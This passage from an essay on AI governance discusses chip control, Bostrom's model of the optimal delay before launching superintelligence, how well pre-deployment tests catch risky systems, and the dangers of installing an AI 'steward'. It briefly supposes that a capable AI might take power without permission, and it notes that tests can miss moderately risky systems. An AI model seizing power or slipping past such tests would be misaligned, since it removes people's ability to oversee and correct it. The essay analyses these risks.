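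Barnett disagrees and sees chip production as a bottleneck, because a handful of factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. He seems to be right for now, but he expects better training methods to make chips matter less, so he and his critics differ mostly over how much time controlling chips could gain. A society that followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice would also find it easier to dismiss a steward, because it would have kept defences that did not depend on one.

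### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts what people lose while they wait. He considers only people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise the average time they have left from 40 years to 1,400. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everybody at once, it still raises life expectancy when

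$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40 \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 97\%$$

This doesn't make a 97 per cent risk acceptable, since few people would stake the life they have on a small chance of a very long one. It also compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety work reduces the danger over time, and the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

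where *p*₀ is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1400. (If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero.) If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, people should wait about seven years, until it is about 10 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at once, because waiting would cost more lives than it saved.

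Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full use. But Barnett thinks control becomes much harder at the same point, because nobody can prove that a finished model no longer exists. People would then face a compressed form of the Collingridge dilemma, learning most about the system just as they were losing the ability to get rid of it.

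Tests during the pause would catch the worst systems. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with an 80 per cent risk would pass all five tests about once in 3,000 tries. But a system with a 20 per cent risk would pass all five 33 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk would do so 59 per cent of the time, so people could easily confuse the two.

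Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should usually want an earlier launch, since they have less time left to lose. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Bostrom's argument concerns launching superintelligence, not giving it uncontested power. If a superintelligent AI could develop medicines while people kept the authority to approve them, most of the lives in his calculation would not depend on installing a steward, and people could take much longer to decide whether to install one. Launching such an AI without giving it power might be difficult, because an AI that could cure ageing might also be able to take power without permission.

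Whoever had the authority to install a steward might also delay it forever. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps deciding to enter the cold water in a minute. Normally a rival would end the delay by going ahead, but a single international body would have none. It would also have to stop everyone else from building a steward, and Bostrom shares Belrose's worry that enforcing a halt could lead towards tyranny. Refusing a steward permanently could therefore require an institution with many of a steward's powers.
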